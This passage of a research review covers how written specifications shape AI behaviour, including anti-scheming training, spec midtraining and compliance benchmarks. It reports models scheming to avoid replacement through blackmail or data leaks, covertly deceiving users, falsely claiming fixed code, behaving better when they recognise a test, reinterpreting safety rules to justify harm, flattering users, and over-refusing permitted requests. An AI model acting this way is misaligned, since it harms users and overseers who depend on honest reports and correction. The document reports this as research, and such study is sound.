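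In earlier methods, developers used their rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. Here the model also learns the wording of the rules. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take untraceable payments for a porn site. Although the prompt doesn't include the policy, the model, o1, decodes the message, recalls the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses.

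OpenAI reports that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other models of the time. But those models differ from o1 in many ways, and the announcement doesn't compare o1 with the same model reading the rules at answer time instead of being trained on them, which would show what the training added. The usual objections to supplying the rules each time, listed in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), are reasonable arguments rather than measurements: a complete policy is long, reading it slows the model down, and the model may miss the clause that matters.

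Their experiments suggest that a model can keep older habits after it has been trained on new rules. They had larger reasoning models write the training examples for six small ones, then attacked the small models with prompts designed to get unsafe answers. A small model that gave an unsafe answer often answered the same prompt safely in more than half of eight tries. Unsafe answers also left the model in an internal state closer to that of the model before this training. When they chose the answer whose state was furthest from the earlier model's, successful attacks fell by 28 to 35 percent on average, depending on the test, but the models did somewhat worse at maths and general knowledge.

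OpenAI's own models learned from examples written by a comparable model, so they may have absorbed the rules better. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model reliably follows a rule, because it may comply with the request on the next attempt.

### The anti-scheming test

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) applies deliberative alignment to a short specification against deception. The specification's first rule forbids covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Other rules require the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and escalate if it can't comply.

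OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured covert actions in more than 180 simulated situations unlike those in the training. After training, the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. Deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where a model might claim to have fixed code that it hadn't. The two measures use different methods, so the drops aren't directly comparable, but the second result is probably closer to what users would notice.

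The trained models quoted the specification in their reasoning and applied it to new tasks. This is consistent with the rules guiding them, although stated reasoning is weak evidence of what caused an answer. The training also made the models more likely to recognise a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

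### Model spec midtraining

A test of whether a document used in training governs a model's behavior should change the document and check whether the behavior changes too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, using cheese as the example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

The researchers wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers then had a model generate many documents discussing each specification, and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set. This stage, called midtraining, comes after the general training on text and before the model learns to hold conversations. Finally, they trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences.

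The copies then differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The one with the affordability specification preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Since only the specification differed, it must have caused these differences. This is the altered-document test applied to training, and it gives better evidence that a model uses a document than the model's ability to quote its rules.

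Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. Their specification explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the model on simple conversations without tools, which were very different from the tests.

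| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is their deliberative baseline. Neither midtraining nor example conversations alone did nearly as well as the two combined. Apparently the model learns the principles from the documents and learns to act on them from the conversations. Midtraining also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example.

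The baseline uses only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI adds, so the table doesn't show that midtraining beats the full method. Midtraining's advantage also shrank with more data. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero harmful actions with the baseline too, so the test had become too easy to separate the methods.

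After training on a specification with five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20 percent of cases. Adding an explanation of each rule reduced the rate to 2 percent, while adding about the same amount of text as more detailed rules reduced it only to 12 percent. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 6 percent to zero with explanations and to 2 percent with detailed rules. Both additions also reduced harmful actions overall, but a model that has learned why a rule exists seems less likely to find a way around it.

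In the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader doubted that these models could recite their specification, because the training documents discuss it without reproducing it. For this report, how a model behaves matters more than what it can recite. Another commenter suggested that a model which already has a sense of its own identity might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see and merely play along. The cheese experiment avoids this problem by using a model that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, but it could affect the tests of harmful actions, which used models that had.

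### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic had found that earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in such fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it explained its reasons. Training on the new set brought the rate down to about 3 percent.

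A much smaller dataset did as well, even though it looked nothing like the tests. It consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted each response, then revised it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. The trained model misbehaved about 1 percent of the time with this last revision and 19 percent without it. As in deliberative alignment, the researchers used the document to produce the training answers, then removed it from the prompt. But here the reasons were in the answer itself, because the researchers had switched off Claude's private reasoning.

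Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well. In one series of experiments, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories involved blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than conversations did. The researchers suggest that models learn facts mainly from document-like text, while conversations mostly teach them how to use what they know.

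The researchers checked whether the models had only memorised the text. Models that recalled more of the constitution also answered open questions better and committed less blackmail, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But more training text could have improved all three separately. The models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked "what do you think". This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently know a description of its intended character without fully adopting it.

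### Why OpenAI's result was different

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, seems to contradict these findings. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in reasoning, maths and coding. The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but didn't differ significantly on tests of agents, such as whether a model cheats at an impossible programming task.

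| Study | Content of the documents | Training afterwards | Result in tests of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's own specification, with reasons | Conversations that follow the specification | Large improvement |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | General conversations, some with added safety training | Large improvement |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs choosing good or bad actions | Reasoning, maths and coding, with no safety training | No clear difference |

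OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Li and colleagues 41 million, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that OpenAI left out the safety training that would have followed, to isolate the effect of the documents. Its experiment therefore resembles Li and colleagues' midtraining-only condition, which also did poorly. OpenAI also says it hadn't tried documents that teach knowledge of a model's specification.

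This can't be the full explanation. Anthropic found a significant improvement from training on fictional stories followed only by general conversations, which is fairly close to what OpenAI did. The main remaining difference is OpenAI's long reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which may have outweighed the effect. Anthropic's evidence that the effect lasts comes from reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

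The results also conflict less than they seem to. In the blackmail scenario among OpenAI's conversational tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, and both did substantially better than the copy trained on neither. Anthropic measured blackmail more than any other behaviour, so its gains might be smaller on other kinds of misconduct, such as cheating at programming tasks. Training models on each company's documents and running them through the other company's tests would resolve much of the apparent conflict.

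The example conversations may also matter more than the documents. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to adapt the method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In that attempt, fine-tuning on conversations instilled the traits, and they held up even in situations unlike those in training.

### Measuring adherence to a specification

Publishing a specification doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users more, contrary to OpenAI's specification. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and proposes as a minimum standard that a company's model should satisfy the company's specification when judged by the company's own model.

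The researchers split each specification into statements, had GPT-4.1 write test prompts, and kept 20 for each statement. The model under test answered the prompts, and a judge marked whether each answer complied. Anthropic's models complied in 81.6 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9 percent and Google's in 64 percent. Google's score is hard to interpret because the researchers tested its models against rules that Google DeepMind wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an older research chatbot. The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad answers, so the scores don't show how often the models break their rules in normal use.

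A model can also follow a specification without using it. Claude models followed OpenAI's specification better overall than OpenAI's own models did, although Anthropic trains them on a different document. Many rules in any specification describe what a sensible assistant would do anyway, just as many statements in a manual match what a model learned in training.

An unusual rule gives better evidence, for the same reason a marker fact does. OpenAI's specification at the time required most refusals to be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT models did this, while most others wrote longer refusals. That pattern is hard to explain unless the specification, or the preferences behind it, influenced the GPT models.

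A low score can come from a flaw in the document or an error by the judge. One statement in OpenAI's specification told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, the judges marked the answers as violations. The judges applied the wording correctly, but few people would want a model to withhold CPR instructions.

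Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such problems on a large scale in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as fairness to poor customers and a company's profits, and compared twelve models' answers. In more than 70,000 cases, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

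They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five violated it 5 to 13 times more often in the cases where the twelve models disagreed strongly. Many of these cases involved contradictions in the specification. For example, one principle requires the model to assume good intentions, and another restricts information that a person with bad intentions could misuse. More training can't make a model satisfy both when they conflict. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately with one another, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

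*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that OpenAI changes its specification and its models on separate schedules, and doesn't disclose which version of the specification it used to train a given model. This makes outside audits harder, because a model that breaks a rule in the current specification may have faithfully learned an earlier version.

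### Specifications given only in the prompt

A business that uses someone else's model usually has to put its rules in the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, tested 33 models this way with 1,500 requests in five settings, including children's stories, health education and travel planning. Each setting had about 20 rules, half about safety and half about matters such as content and format. An answer that broke any safety rule scored zero. Any other answer scored

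0.3 + 0.7 × (share of the other applicable rules that it followed)

A safe answer that followed seven of ten rules would therefore score 0.79.

Most models averaged below 65 percent. GPT-5-chat did best at 82 percent, followed by GPT-4.1 at 69. The gap between these two came from the safety rules, which GPT-5-chat followed fully in 94 percent of answers and GPT-4.1 in 79. They followed the other rules about equally well. Two-thirds of the requests were unsafe, and the researchers had disguised them to make them harder to recognise, so a typical business would see fewer violations.

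Reasoning about the rules before answering improved scores. Qwen3-14B scored 51 percent without written reasoning and 57 percent with it. It reached 63 percent when the researchers made it reason through the content rules first, then the safety rules, and then check all of them together. This added fewer than 300 tokens to the average response.

These scores don't show how much the supplied rules contributed, because the researchers never ran the requests without them. GPT-5-chat might have avoided most unsafe answers without the rules because of its training. The researchers credit much of its lead to that training, which suggests that rules in a prompt work best when they agree with what the model has already learned to do.

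Trained habits can also override the rules in a prompt. Two small models with extra safety training broke few safety rules but followed only 37 percent of the other rules, largely because they refused so often. A model with one fixed habit of refusing can't serve both a children's publisher and a security company well, because they need different limits.

### What to train and what to supply

A developer can correct a supplied rule in a minute, and the next answer can reflect the change. A trained disposition takes up no space in the context and still works when nobody supplies the relevant rule. But correcting it requires more training and testing, and until then the model keeps acting on the old version.

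This favours using training for conduct that should hold everywhere and change slowly, such as not deceiving users. It also favours general reasons over detailed instructions in the document, because general reasons probably go out of date more slowly, and they cover cases that nobody listed.

The two best-known specifications have both moved in this direction. Anthropic's "Claude's new constitution", published in January 2026, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially serious cases. OpenAI's "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", from October 2026, organises its guidance around five values and drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI says more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to train models to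 understand why the principles matter. It also keeps firm limits. Both approaches fit the finding that explanations and detailed rules each help.

Facts that change belong in a document. A shop might train its assistant to check the returns policy before telling customers how long they have to return an item, and leave the figure of 45 days in the policy. If the shop also trained the assistant on that figure, the assistant would answer correctly without opening the policy until the shop changed the period to 30 days. After that, the assistant would have to use the policy's figure over the one it had memorized.
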